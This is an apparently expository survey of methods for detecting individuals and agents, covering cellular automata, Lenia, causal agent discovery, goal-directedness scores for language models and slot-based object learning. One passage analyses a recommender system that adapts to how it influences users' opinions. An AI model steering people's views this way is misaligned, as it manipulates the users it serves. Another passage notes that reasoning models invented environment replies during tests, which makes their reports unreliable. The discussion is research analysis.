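A cell whose causal state occurs in half the cells of the history scores 1 bit, and a cell whose causal state occurs in one of every 1,024 cells scores 10 bits. Every cell scores zero in a constant grid or a grid of independent random cells, because all the cells share a single causal state.

To estimate the states, the program takes the observed pasts in random order. It adds each one to the first existing group whose futures do not differ significantly from its own, or starts a new group if there is none. Using the same settings for rules 110 and 54, with light cones three steps deep, the filter picked out the particles of both, although the two rules have completely different backgrounds and particles. For rule 54, the background came out light, the particles grey and most of the collisions darkest. The filter also showed particles that are hard to see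 by eye, which are slight phase shifts in the background.

This score measures how rare a causal state is within one recording. If each of a glider's causal states occupies one cell in a million, each scores about 20 bits. In a grid crowded with gliders, the same states might each occupy one cell in a hundred and score under 7 bits, even though the glider itself is the same.

The second filter, local sensitivity, replaces a small patch with every possible pattern in turn, runs the automaton forward each time and measures how much of the later grid changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most of the tests on elementary automata, the patch was three cells wide and the run lasted ten steps. Particles scored high and the background scored low, because most changes to the background disappear or stay local.

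The sensitivity and complexity filters can score the same structure differently. Rules 22 and 146 both produce what looks like noise, but the sensitivity filter showed that rule 22 is equally unstable everywhere, while rule 146 has distinct regions separated by wandering walls. The walls had low sensitivity because the chaotic regions on either side determine where they go, so the walls themselves have little influence on what happens next. They had high complexity because predicting them takes more information. Under rule 110, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.014.

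Sensitivity takes a lot of computation in two dimensions. An automaton with four colours and nine-cell patches has 262,143 changes to try at every cell. Sensitivity also fails to pick out anything under linear rules, which add up neighbouring cells and keep only whether the sum is odd or even. Under these rules a change spreads in the same shape wherever it starts, so every cell gets the same score.

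Both filters mark cells, but the observer must still group the marked cells into objects and decide which marks at successive steps belong to the same object.

### Scoring what a candidate carries forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, score a whole candidate at once. The candidate is a group of variables S, and everything else is its environment E. The journal version, *The information theory of individuality* (2020), defines individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future, and it distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven forms by how much they depend on their environment. The 2014 preprint uses these quantities, where n is the time step:

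$$A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n), \qquad A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n), \qquad nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$$

A* is the information that the candidate's present state gives about its next state, and A is what remains of that information once the environment is known. Both measure autonomy, but only A* counts information that the candidate shares with its environment. The third quantity, nC, measures how much the environment adds to the prediction, and so how far the candidate is from being closed. The difference A* − A measures "non-trivial closure", which is high when the candidate holds information about its environment, so that its next state can be predicted without further input.

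Three one-bit systems show how the scores differ. In all of them, 0 and 1 are equally common.

| What happens at each step | A* | A | nC | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S keeps its value 90 percent of the time, whatever E does | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| S and E are always equal and keep their shared value 90 percent of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| E is a new coin flip, and S changes exactly when E is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

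The first two systems behave identically if we look only at S, so A* can't distinguish them. A drops to zero in the second because the environment contains a copy of S. The third system is the XOR function, the same pattern as the two coins that determined T only together. Krakauer and colleagues use XOR as their standard example of synergy. They expect A* − A to be high when an individual and its environment are in "complex synergistic relationships", but here it is −1, so the formula seems to conflict with their interpretation of it.

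One proposed way to find a boundary is to add variables to the candidate one at a time and stop when an addition no longer improves its prediction of its own future. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) points out that this avoids checking all 2^n − 2 candidates for n variables.

However, the stopping rule has a problem because A* and A never decrease when the candidate grows, as Krakauer and colleagues prove. Two unrelated bits of the first kind in the table have a joint A* of 1.06, twice the score of either, so the procedure would merge them. Krakauer and colleagues argue informally that adding a second animal's limbs to the first animal would not help predict the first. That is true, but A* also counts prediction of the limbs.

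Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, dealt with this by dividing the score by group size. They applied the organismal score, A*, to Tangled Nature, an artificial-life model in which 1,024 possible species affect one another's reproductive success and offspring sometimes mutate into another species. For each mutation rate they ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations, and for each group size they scored 10,000 combinations of species.

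At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher scores per species than single species did, and the best size was five or six. The best size fell to three at a rate of 0.04 and to one at 0.042 and 0.045. Beyond about 0.05, no stable populations remained. The model contains no explicit group-level interactions, so these groups emerged from reproduction and mutation. Because the scores are averages over many combinations, they can be used to find the scale at which the ecosystem is predictable, but not which six species belong together. *Community First Theory* (2026) applies measures of the same family to dividing *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism.

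The score works better for species than for gliders, because it evaluates a fixed set of variables and a glider soon moves to different cells. Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani instead look for integrated patterns that extend through space and time, so a pattern can occupy different cells at different steps. Researchers working on Lenia, described next, cite this proposal and Krakauer's as ways to detect individuals automatically, but say that both are still difficult to implement.

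### Patterns that survive obstacles

Lenia is a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which cells can take any value between 0 and 1. At each step a cell takes weighted sums of the values around it, converts them into growth or decay, and adds the result to its own value. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for rules and starting patterns that produce moving objects able to survive collisions. Earlier Lenia gliders, which people had found largely by hand, often died when they hit something.

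They used a grid of 256 by 256 cells with two channels. One held fixed obstacles that destroy any living matter touching them. The other held the matter itself, under ten rules with 132 adjustable parameters in total. The search worked as follows:

1. Try 40 random settings and record where the matter ends up after 50 steps.
2. Choose a target position, usually a little beyond those already reached.
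3. Start from the recorded setting that came closest, often with random changes, and adjust it by gradient descent so that the matter forms a disk at the target.
4. Test the result with 20 random arrangements of obstacles, record it, and return to step 2, for 120 rounds in total.

The left half of the grid had no obstacles and the right half had eight, so the settings first produced patterns that moved and later produced patterns that could get past obstacles.

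Hamon and colleagues then tested automatically whether each setting had produced an "agent". They ran each one for 2,000 steps, forty times longer than in the search, and required three things. The total mass at the end had to be above zero and below about 10 percent of the grid. The average mass over the first 500 steps and the average over the last 500 had to be within a factor of two of each other. The matter had to form a single body, with no two pieces too far apart to influence each other. They counted an agent as moving if its centre travelled more than 100 cells from its starting point in the first 1,000 steps.

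For the obstacle test they placed 24 obstacles, one of them directly in the agent's path, and repeated this 50 times. A moving agent that survived more than 95 percent of the runs counted as a "sensorimotor agent". Ten searches gave these results:

| Method | Settings produced | Moving agents | Moving agents that passed the obstacle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 1,600 | 486 | 261 |
| Random search | 117,000 | 30 | 20 |

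The guided search found 16 times as many moving agents as random search, with each method using about 117,000 simulations. About 54 percent of its moving agents passed the obstacle test for robustness, compared with 67 percent of those from random search, partly because its count includes settings from the early, obstacle-free rounds. Its best agents were faster among obstacles, and nine of the ten searches produced at least one sensorimotor agent.

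The agents also coped with conditions absent from the search, including 48 obstacles, cells that updated at random times, and changes of scale, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. When several agents shared a grid, some kept separate bodies even though all were made of identical cells following identical rules. Hamon and colleagues suspect that the search had selected for rules that suppress excess growth, whether or not the extra cells come from another agent. Other agents travelled side by side, and some collisions between two agents produced a third. The researchers observed these behaviours by watching simulations and did not measure how often they occurred.

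This test is a crude but clear detector. It checks whether matter stays together. It doesn't compare the agent with its surroundings or, as causal tests of agency do, check whether the agent would behave differently if its actions had other effects. A motionless blob also passes as an agent. Two healthy agents at opposite ends of the grid fail because the test requires a single body.

### Two exact copies

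All the measures so far handle duplicates poorly. Filters mark two identical gliders the same way, and A falls to zero for a system whose environment contains its copy. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, starts from this problem. Doubrovinski states that he proposed the main ideas and directed the revisions, and that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the results, ran the computations and wrote the text.

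The preprint measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. If one pattern is an exact copy of another, a very short program turns either into the other, however complicated they are. Their contents therefore cannot show that there are two objects rather than one object described twice. The copies differ in their causal relations, because changing one changes its future and need not affect the other's.

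Watching for longer doesn't help either. Suppose each cell in a row stores two bits. In the first automaton nothing ever changes, and in the second, every cell's second bit moves one cell to the right at each step. If all the second bits start at 0 and the first bits contain two copies of some pattern, the two automata look identical forever. But changing the second bits of the left copy eventually affects the right copy in the second automaton and never does in the first. The preprint's other example shows that recording whether a change has any effect isn't enough. One automaton carries changes to a pattern forward intact and another reduces them to one bit per cell, yet both have the same record of what affects what.

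Doubrovinski therefore measures how much information about a change arrives. An earlier region transmits to a later one if two conditions hold for a chosen threshold k:

- A program of at most k bits can locate the later region from the rule, the earlier region, the times and the unchanged surroundings.
- For at least three quarters of all the contents that we could put in the earlier region, the later region's content and at most k more bits are enough to work out which one we chose.

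The two regions are separated if, for at least three quarters of those contents, the later region contains at most k bits of information about the choice. A lineage is a sequence of regions, one per step, in which the content changes by at most k bits from one step to the next and every region transmits to all the later ones. Lineages that transmit to one another, directly or through other lineages, make up one individual.

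This gives an answer to the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one while someone reassembles the old planks into a second ship. Before the work starts, a change to the original ship would show up in one or both later ships, so there is one individual. Afterwards, a change to either ship stays in that ship, so there are two individuals, and there is no further answer to which is the original.

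Requiring gradual change is not enough to exclude paths that leave the pattern. If a starting pattern is simple, a short program computes the whole history of the grid, including the empty parts. A path that starts at the glider and moves off into empty space then takes only a few bits per step to describe, so it would count as a continuous history of the glider. A complicated pattern restricts the path more. For a random square of 100 by 100 cells and a threshold of 10 bits per step, a path needs roughly 1,000 steps to lose the pattern's 10,000 bits. For simple patterns, only transmission can exclude the path into empty space.

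### Splitting under the parity rule

The main theorem concerns a two-dimensional automaton with the parity rule, in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single 1 on an empty grid becomes four 1s, one on each side of the starting cell. At the second step, the cells diagonal to the start each have two neighbours equal to 1, and the starting cell has four, so all of these become 0. This leaves four 1s, each two cells from the start. Similarly, at any step t that is a power of two, the single 1 has become four 1s, each t cells from the start. A larger pattern evolves as the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns its individual 1s would produce, so at step 16 a ten-by-ten pattern has become four exact copies, each 16 cells from the original.

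Between these times the four regions look scrambled, but each still determines the whole original pattern. A change travels at most one cell per step, and the four regions move apart at that speed, so once they are far enough apart, a change in one can't reach another. Doubrovinski uses this to prove that a square pattern q cells wide has split into four separate individuals by step q, and that this result holds over a range of about q² threshold values. For the ten-by-ten pattern, that is roughly 100 values, minus a constant that the proof doesn't specify.

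The theorem starts from four lineages chosen by hand. A search for all regions from which the original pattern can be recovered would also return false candidates, such as the outer half of the eastern copy together with the outer half of the western one. This combination has the right size and contains all the information, so the definition excludes it by requiring a descendant to be connected. For a four-by-four pattern, a search over square regions of the same size found four that determine the original in most steps, but 16 in steps 12 and 20. The preprint proves that all descendants lie at the four fronts when the step number is a large power of two, but only conjectures that an unrestricted search would count four individuals at every step from q onwards.

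The theorem also holds for every starting pattern, including an entirely empty square, because it describes the splitting of a patch's capacity to carry changes, and under the parity rule an empty patch has as much of that capacity as any other. Autonomy, the preprint's closest equivalent to a Markov blanket, has the same difficulty. A region is autonomous if changes to it arrive in full at some later region, while changes to the ring of cells around it contribute at most k bits there. Under the parity rule, the ring's contribution depends only on the regions' shapes and positions, so no region is more autonomous than another of the same shape. Doubrovinski suggests that a useful example would need a membrane that repairs itself after a disturbance, and leaves constructing one as an open problem.

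### A glider, a collision and an empty region

The definitions give quite different results when applied to the Game of Life. The table shows the results inferred from the definitions and the closest experiments, with particles in elementary automata used as proxies for gliders.

| Method | A lone glider | Two colliding gliders | An empty region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local complexity | Stands out because its local histories are rare | The collision stands out most | Close to zero |
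| Local sensitivity | High | High, since a small change can alter the outcome | Low, since most small changes die out |
| A* | High only if the variables move with the glider | Each glider predicts its future worse than the pair does | Zero, because nothing varies |
| The Lenia agency test | Passes | Fails while the gliders are far apart, and may pass if one body remains | Fails |
| Transmission of changes | Probably fails | One individual if changes pass between them | Probably fails |

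The last row is the most surprising, because the method that best handles the problem of copies seems to exclude the glider, the standard example of an individual. A three-by-three box has 512 possible contents, and only four of them are gliders travelling in a given direction. So if we replace a glider with one of the other contents at random, the region where the glider would have been 400 steps later is nearly always empty, and we can't tell from an empty region which content we chose. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because nine bits are enough to specify any of the 512 contents. Above roughly that level, every region that is easy to locate would count as a descendant, including the empty ones.

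The parity rule passes this test because it preserves every change, while the Game of Life fails because it destroys most of them. Living things fall in between. A cell repairs much of the damage it suffers, which erases information about that damage. A definition that requires an individual to preserve nearly every change therefore treats successful repair as evidence against individuality. The Lenia test instead counts an agent as the same individual if it recovers from an obstacle and stays in one piece.

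## Telling agents from other objects by intervening

A good result is weak evidence that something acts for a purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

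"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. To test for this, an experimenter changes the consequences of a system's actions and checks whether the system then acts differently. The cellular-automaton experiments instead changed a pattern and tracked where the change went.

### The mouse on the ice

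In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The three variables are the direction the mouse chooses (D), the position it reaches (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). D affects X, and X affects U.

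Suppose the mouse always goes right, which is the best choice. A clockwork mouse that can only turn right would produce the same recording. To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism, a second variable that fixes how the first depends on its parents. The mechanism of X is the iciness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese's usual location q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes p or q for many trials in a row, so the mouse can learn about the change, and then records the policy it settles on. Pushing the mouse to one side in a single trial would give it no chance to adapt.

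The chances of getting the cheese under different experiments are:

| Experiment | Going right | Going left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice reverses most moves (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| A coin flip decides who gets cheese, whatever the position | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either, however icy the floor |
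| A coin flip decides the position, whatever the direction | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either, wherever the cheese is |

The procedure uses these experiments as follows:

1. Take each pair of variables, including the mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed, change one and draw an arrow to the other if it responds. The second and third rows produce arrows from the cheese's location and the iciness to the policy.
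2. For each arrow between mechanisms, cut the first variable off from its effects and check whether the response remains. In the fourth row, position no longer affects the cheese, and the mouse stops responding to the ice. Position therefore mattered only as a means. The arrow from the cheese's location survives because nothing in the diagram depends on U.
3. Cut the second variable off from its effects and check that the response disappears. In the fifth row, the mouse's direction achieves nothing, and it stops responding to the cheese's location.
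4. Call an arrow that passes both checks terminal. The variable whose mechanism it points to is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism it starts from is a goal.

In the resulting diagram, D is a decision, X is an ordinary chance variable and U is the goal. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Step 3 excludes responses that serve no purpose. If a magnet under the cheese steered a toy mouse, the toy would still turn towards the cheese when its direction had no effect on its position, so the procedure wouldn't label its turning a decision.

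By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) the same way. The training process adapts if the consequences of the network's actions change, but the finished network, whose weights are fixed, generally doesn't.

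They also apply the procedure on paper to a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which changes the system's policy. The system then adapts to how it influences people, which is a sign of goal-directed influence under the definition.

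### What the experimenter has to supply

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct diagram under five assumptions, some of them demanding. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism to any rule. The agents must learn of each change and respond optimally. They must also not switch arbitrarily between equally good policies, because a mouse that did so in the last two rows of the table could appear to respond to the ice or the cheese. A small change can also fail to reveal a real agent. If p is lowered from 0.75 to 0.60, right is still the best direction, so even a perfectly rational mouse would not change its behavior.

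The procedure also makes an assumption about how decisions connect to goals. When a person and a robot share a goal, it merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choices affect its goal only through other people's policies. For example, suppose good service benefits a shop only because customers who think well of it come back. If the diagram has no direct route from today's service to the shop's income, the procedure labels service a chance variable.

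The experimenter also chooses the variables, and the labels depend on that choice. In one of the paper's examples, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out correctness makes it the goal. Each description is reasonable, but none shows which physical parts belong to the agent.

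MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves. The cheese's position can be modelled as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes or as a mechanism to which its policy adapts. The algorithm finds an agent only in the second model, although both describe essentially the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues also call the algorithm theoretical rather than practical, and there appear to be no published runs of it on a trained network.

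### Agents and devices

An earlier method needs only a recording of a system's inputs and actions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the recording. A device follows a table that gives an action for each context. An agent pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

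where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goal-seeking models, and M_d is the same for the device models.

The test used an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models predict each move using only the object's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 contexts. In each agent model, the object tries to reach one of the balloons. Suppose the object takes ten steps along a corridor, and each step is the only best move towards the same balloon. The device models start with equal probabilities for the four moves, so they give the first step a probability of 1/4, then 2/5, then 3/6 and so on, or 1 in 286 for all ten. The agent model with the right balloon gives 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, or 1 in 11 for all ten. There are four possible balloons, so this falls to 1 in 44, and the odds favour an agent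 by at least 6.5 to 1.

| Behaviour | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

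When the object headed for one balloon and then switched to another, agent models with a fixed goal did worse than the device models, but agent models that allowed occasional changes of goal did much better. The method may therefore classify an object as a device only because the list of goals was too short. It must also choose one of the two explanations even when both fit badly, as with the random walk.

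The two definitions disagree about trained networks. Orseau and colleagues point out that the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is entirely reactive, yet "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than its weights do. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the same network would generally not be an agent when considered without its training process. Kenton and colleagues also note that a single choice between left and right is too short to compress, so comparing explanations reveals little about it, and that an object that is optimal by accident, like the rock, can pass as an agent.

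Other researchers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that a theory of agency should cover simple systems such as thermostats, which we can treat as if they were agents even if they lack something important. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with having beliefs and goals, instead of comparing predictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether we can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents, because many interpretations can be consistent with the same system.

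### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(\text{action} \mid \text{inputs}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here π_β is the probability that a goal-seeking model gives to the action the system took, and β sets how reliably that model picks the better action. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because the model is as random as its level of success allows. The score is the best-fitting model's average log-probability minus that of guessing. If a mouse that can see the cheese heads towards it 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting model averages −0.50, guessing gives −0.69, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese or always avoids it scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice.

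In a small grid world with a cliff, the score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to 0.008 as the share of random moves rose from 10 to 90 percent. Making the goal easier also lowered the score, from 37.8 for an optimal policy with a one-square target to 18.9 with a four-square target. More policies do well on an easy target, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it.

The score still depends on the chosen variables. Any system that acts predictably scores as maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the environment. The score describes only the situations the system encounters, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest recalculating it after interventions, but they leave this for later work.

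### Tests on language models

The 2025 and 2026 experiments on language models measure goal-directedness without running the full discovery procedure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities on a task:

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

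In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool as often as it liked. The researchers first measured the model's errors when it only had to estimate a block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks with errors of that size. The score is the model's actual improvement over random choice divided by the simulated improvement. If random towers averaged 15 cm, simulated towers 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the score would be two thirds.

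The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. They excluded reasoning models, because those often invented the environment's replies. Most of the eight fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight models are now old, and the score is a poor way to detect unknown agents because the prompt had already given the models their goal.

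Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to an intervention. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate mazes described in text, and then rotated or mirrored the mazes or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to its performance, so the model adapted its moves to the goal's new position, but its weights were fixed and the maze was part of its input. Whether this makes it an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on whether the goal's position is an input or a mechanism, an ambiguity that MacDermott and colleagues identified.

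Another experiment resembles step 2 of the mouse procedure. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key had no use, and the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 percent went towards the key. Most of the key collecting therefore depended on the key being useful. The rest could come from a weak goal of getting the key for its own sake, or from a habit learned from training text in which keys usually matter, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

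Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps determine whether a wrong move reflects a different goal or a mistaken belief about the maze, a question that behaviour alone leaves open.

### What an intervention costs

Interventions can settle cases that observation alone can't. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study how well we can use observations to predict what an AI agent will do after its environment changes. Even if we assume that the agent is competent at its task, the data only place bounds on how it will compare its options. We can be certain that it will avoid an action only when the bounds prove that another action is better. In the mouse example, we can't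 tell from trials with the cheese mostly on the right what the mouse would do if the cheese moved.

The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables, however. With ten two-valued variables and ten mechanisms of two settings each, ruling out a single arrow by the basic method requires checking all 2^18, or 262,144, combinations of the other 18. Each combination that involves a changed mechanism also needs enough trials for the system to adapt. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods, which need further assumptions, and suggest that the approach suits software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

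Some experiments are never permissible, such as disabling a hospital's alarm to find out whether the nurses adapt. Testing whether a person controls a choice means interfering with its consequences, and doing that without consent may itself violate the person's boundary. Researchers can sometimes use changes that happen anyway, such as a new tax or a closed road, but then they can't hold everything else fixed.

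## Learning to divide images and video into objects

A network that learns from photographs has to find the objects without being able to change anything in the scene. The usual approach is to train it to reconstruct each image from a small number of vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object, without anyone outlining or naming the objects.

MONet and IODINE, both from 2019, were early models of this kind. *LinSlot* (2026) classes them as scene-mixture models, which treat an image as a blend of several single-object images, and says they need a lot of computation. IODINE redraws the image several times, revising its slots after comparing each attempt with the original. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) moved the repeated revisions before the drawing stage, so the network draws the image only once. On the same eight processors,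 this cut the training time from about seven days to one.

### Slot Attention step by step

1. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, produces N feature vectors, each describing one patch of the image and its position.
2. The program draws K starting slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and variance it learns in training.
3. It scores how well each patch matches each slot and converts the scores into shares, so that the shares of each patch add up to 1 across the slots.
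4. For each slot, it averages the patch features, weighted by the slot's shares. A small learned network combines this average with the slot's old value to give the new one.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, for three rounds in total.
6. A decoder turns each slot separately into a full-sized picture and a mask. The masks determine how much each picture contributes to each pixel of the final image.

The only training signal is the squared difference between the final image and the original. The share of patch i that goes to slot j is

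$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where x_i is the patch's feature vector, s_j is the slot, and k and q are learned linear maps into a shared space of D dimensions. Dividing by a sum over slots (a softmax) creates competition, because a patch that gives more of itself to one slot gives less to the others. Ordinary attention divides by a sum over patches instead, which would allow every slot to settle on the same large object.

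Suppose that half of an image's patches are red, with features (1, 0), and half are blue, with features (0, 1). Two slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). To simplify the arithmetic, let the score be four times the dot product of patch and slot, and let each slot become its weighted average. The first slot then receives 69 percent of each red patch in the first round, 82 percent in the second and 93 percent in the third. The starting values are random because two slots that started at exactly the same point would stay identical.

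Each slot can hold only a limited amount of information, which favours one object per slot. Suppose five numbers describe an object, two for position and one each for size, colour and shape. If each of two slots holds one of two objects, each slot needs five numbers. If each slot covers half of both objects, each needs all ten, because the decoder draws every slot separately and can't use the numbers in the other slot. If a slot can't hold ten numbers, the second arrangement gives a worse picture. In practice slots usually have room to spare, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. The tendency to group similar patches probably matters too.

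Because all slots start from the same distribution, users can change the number of slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, and with 11 slots it still separated the objects well in scenes of up to ten. *Simplified priors for Object-Centric Learning* (2024) describes a competitive alternative that needs no repeated rounds but loses this flexibility.

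### Scoring a grouping

The usual score, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), counts pairs of pixels that belong together. Let n_ij be the number of pixels of object i that fall in slot j, a_i the number of pixels in object i, b_j the number in slot j, and n the total. Then

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2} + \sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

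The first sum is the number of pairs that are in the same group in the true grouping and also in the same slot, and E is the number of such pairs expected by chance. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

Suppose an image contains a cup and a spoon of three pixels each. One slot covers the cup and one pixel of the spoon, and another covers the rest of the spoon. Four pairs of pixels are together in both the true grouping and the slots, three in the cup and one in the spoon. The true grouping has six pairs and the slots have seven, so E is 6 × 7 / 15, or 2.8. The ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, so one wrong pixel out of six lowers the score from 1 to 0.32.

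Researchers normally leave background pixels out of the ARI and call the result FG-ARI, for foreground. This makes it a poor measure of where an object ends. If one slot held the three-pixel cup plus nine pixels of table, and another held the spoon, the FG-ARI would still be a perfect 1. Mean best overlap (mBO) counts the extra pixels. It finds the mask that best overlaps each true object and averages these overlaps. The overlap is the area the mask and object share divided by the total area they cover together, so the cup would score 3/12, or 0.25.

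Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) leave FG-ARI out of their results in *When Slots Compete*, saying that it favours masks that merge objects. Their method, which merges slots, doubled the FG-ARI score on one data set from 32 to 64 out of 100, a gain they consider misleading. The bias has limits, since a single slot for both the cup and the spoon would score 0.

On three sets of simple artificial images, Slot Attention's FG-ARI was between 91 and 99.5, matching or beating MONet and IODINE. For one set, Locatello and colleagues left out one of five runs, in which the model had cut the images into stripes. The model relied partly on colour, as its score on another set fell from 91 to 69 when the shapes were all white on black.

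### From coloured shapes to photographs

In photographs, an object can have many colours and share some of them with its background. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) found that on MOVi, a set of rendered scenes with realistic scanned objects, Slot Attention did only about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks, and that on photographs it failed to find meaningful groups. A likely reason is that a model can quickly reduce its error by getting the colours roughly right, without finding any objects.

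The paper's model, DINOSAUR, has the slots reconstruct feature vectors instead of pixels. The vectors come from DINO, a separate network trained on images without labels, which turns each patch into a vector. These vectors tend to be similar within an object. The change of target seems to be what matters. A model that received DINO features but reconstructed pixels divided images into stripes, while one that trained its encoder from scratch to reconstruct DINO features found objects about as well as one with a pretrained encoder.

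DINO uses no labels, but people still influenced what it learned. Its training images came from ImageNet, which people assembled by searching for pictures of named things. A network trained on random frames from a security camera might produce features that divide a scene differently.

The decoder also affects the grouping. DINOSAUR was better at separating two objects of the same kind with a simple decoder, which decodes each slot separately. A more powerful decoder that decodes all slots jointly gave tighter masks but tended to put related objects in one slot. For the photographs, the masks were only 14 by 14 patches, so they located object edges coarsely.

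### Using motion

Two identical white cups side by side may look like one group in a photograph, but if somebody lifts one, its pixels move differently from the other's. Some video models therefore use optical flow, the distance and direction each pixel moves between frames, to group pixels that move together. *Self-supervised Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2023) describes motion as particularly useful for separating several objects of the same kind.

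Many video models carry each slot over from one frame to the next, so its mask can follow an object across the image, much as Beck and Ramstead's labels follow a flame along a fuse. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) lists several recent video models that combine slots with DINO features. Motion can't always be used to separate objects, because most photograph collections don't include it and a parked car has the same motion as the road.

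### Choosing the number of slots

A user must choose the number of slots without knowing how many objects there are. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) found in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* that choosing the wrong number, especially during training, makes models split or merge objects. Seven slots is a common choice for photographs, regardless of how many objects they show.

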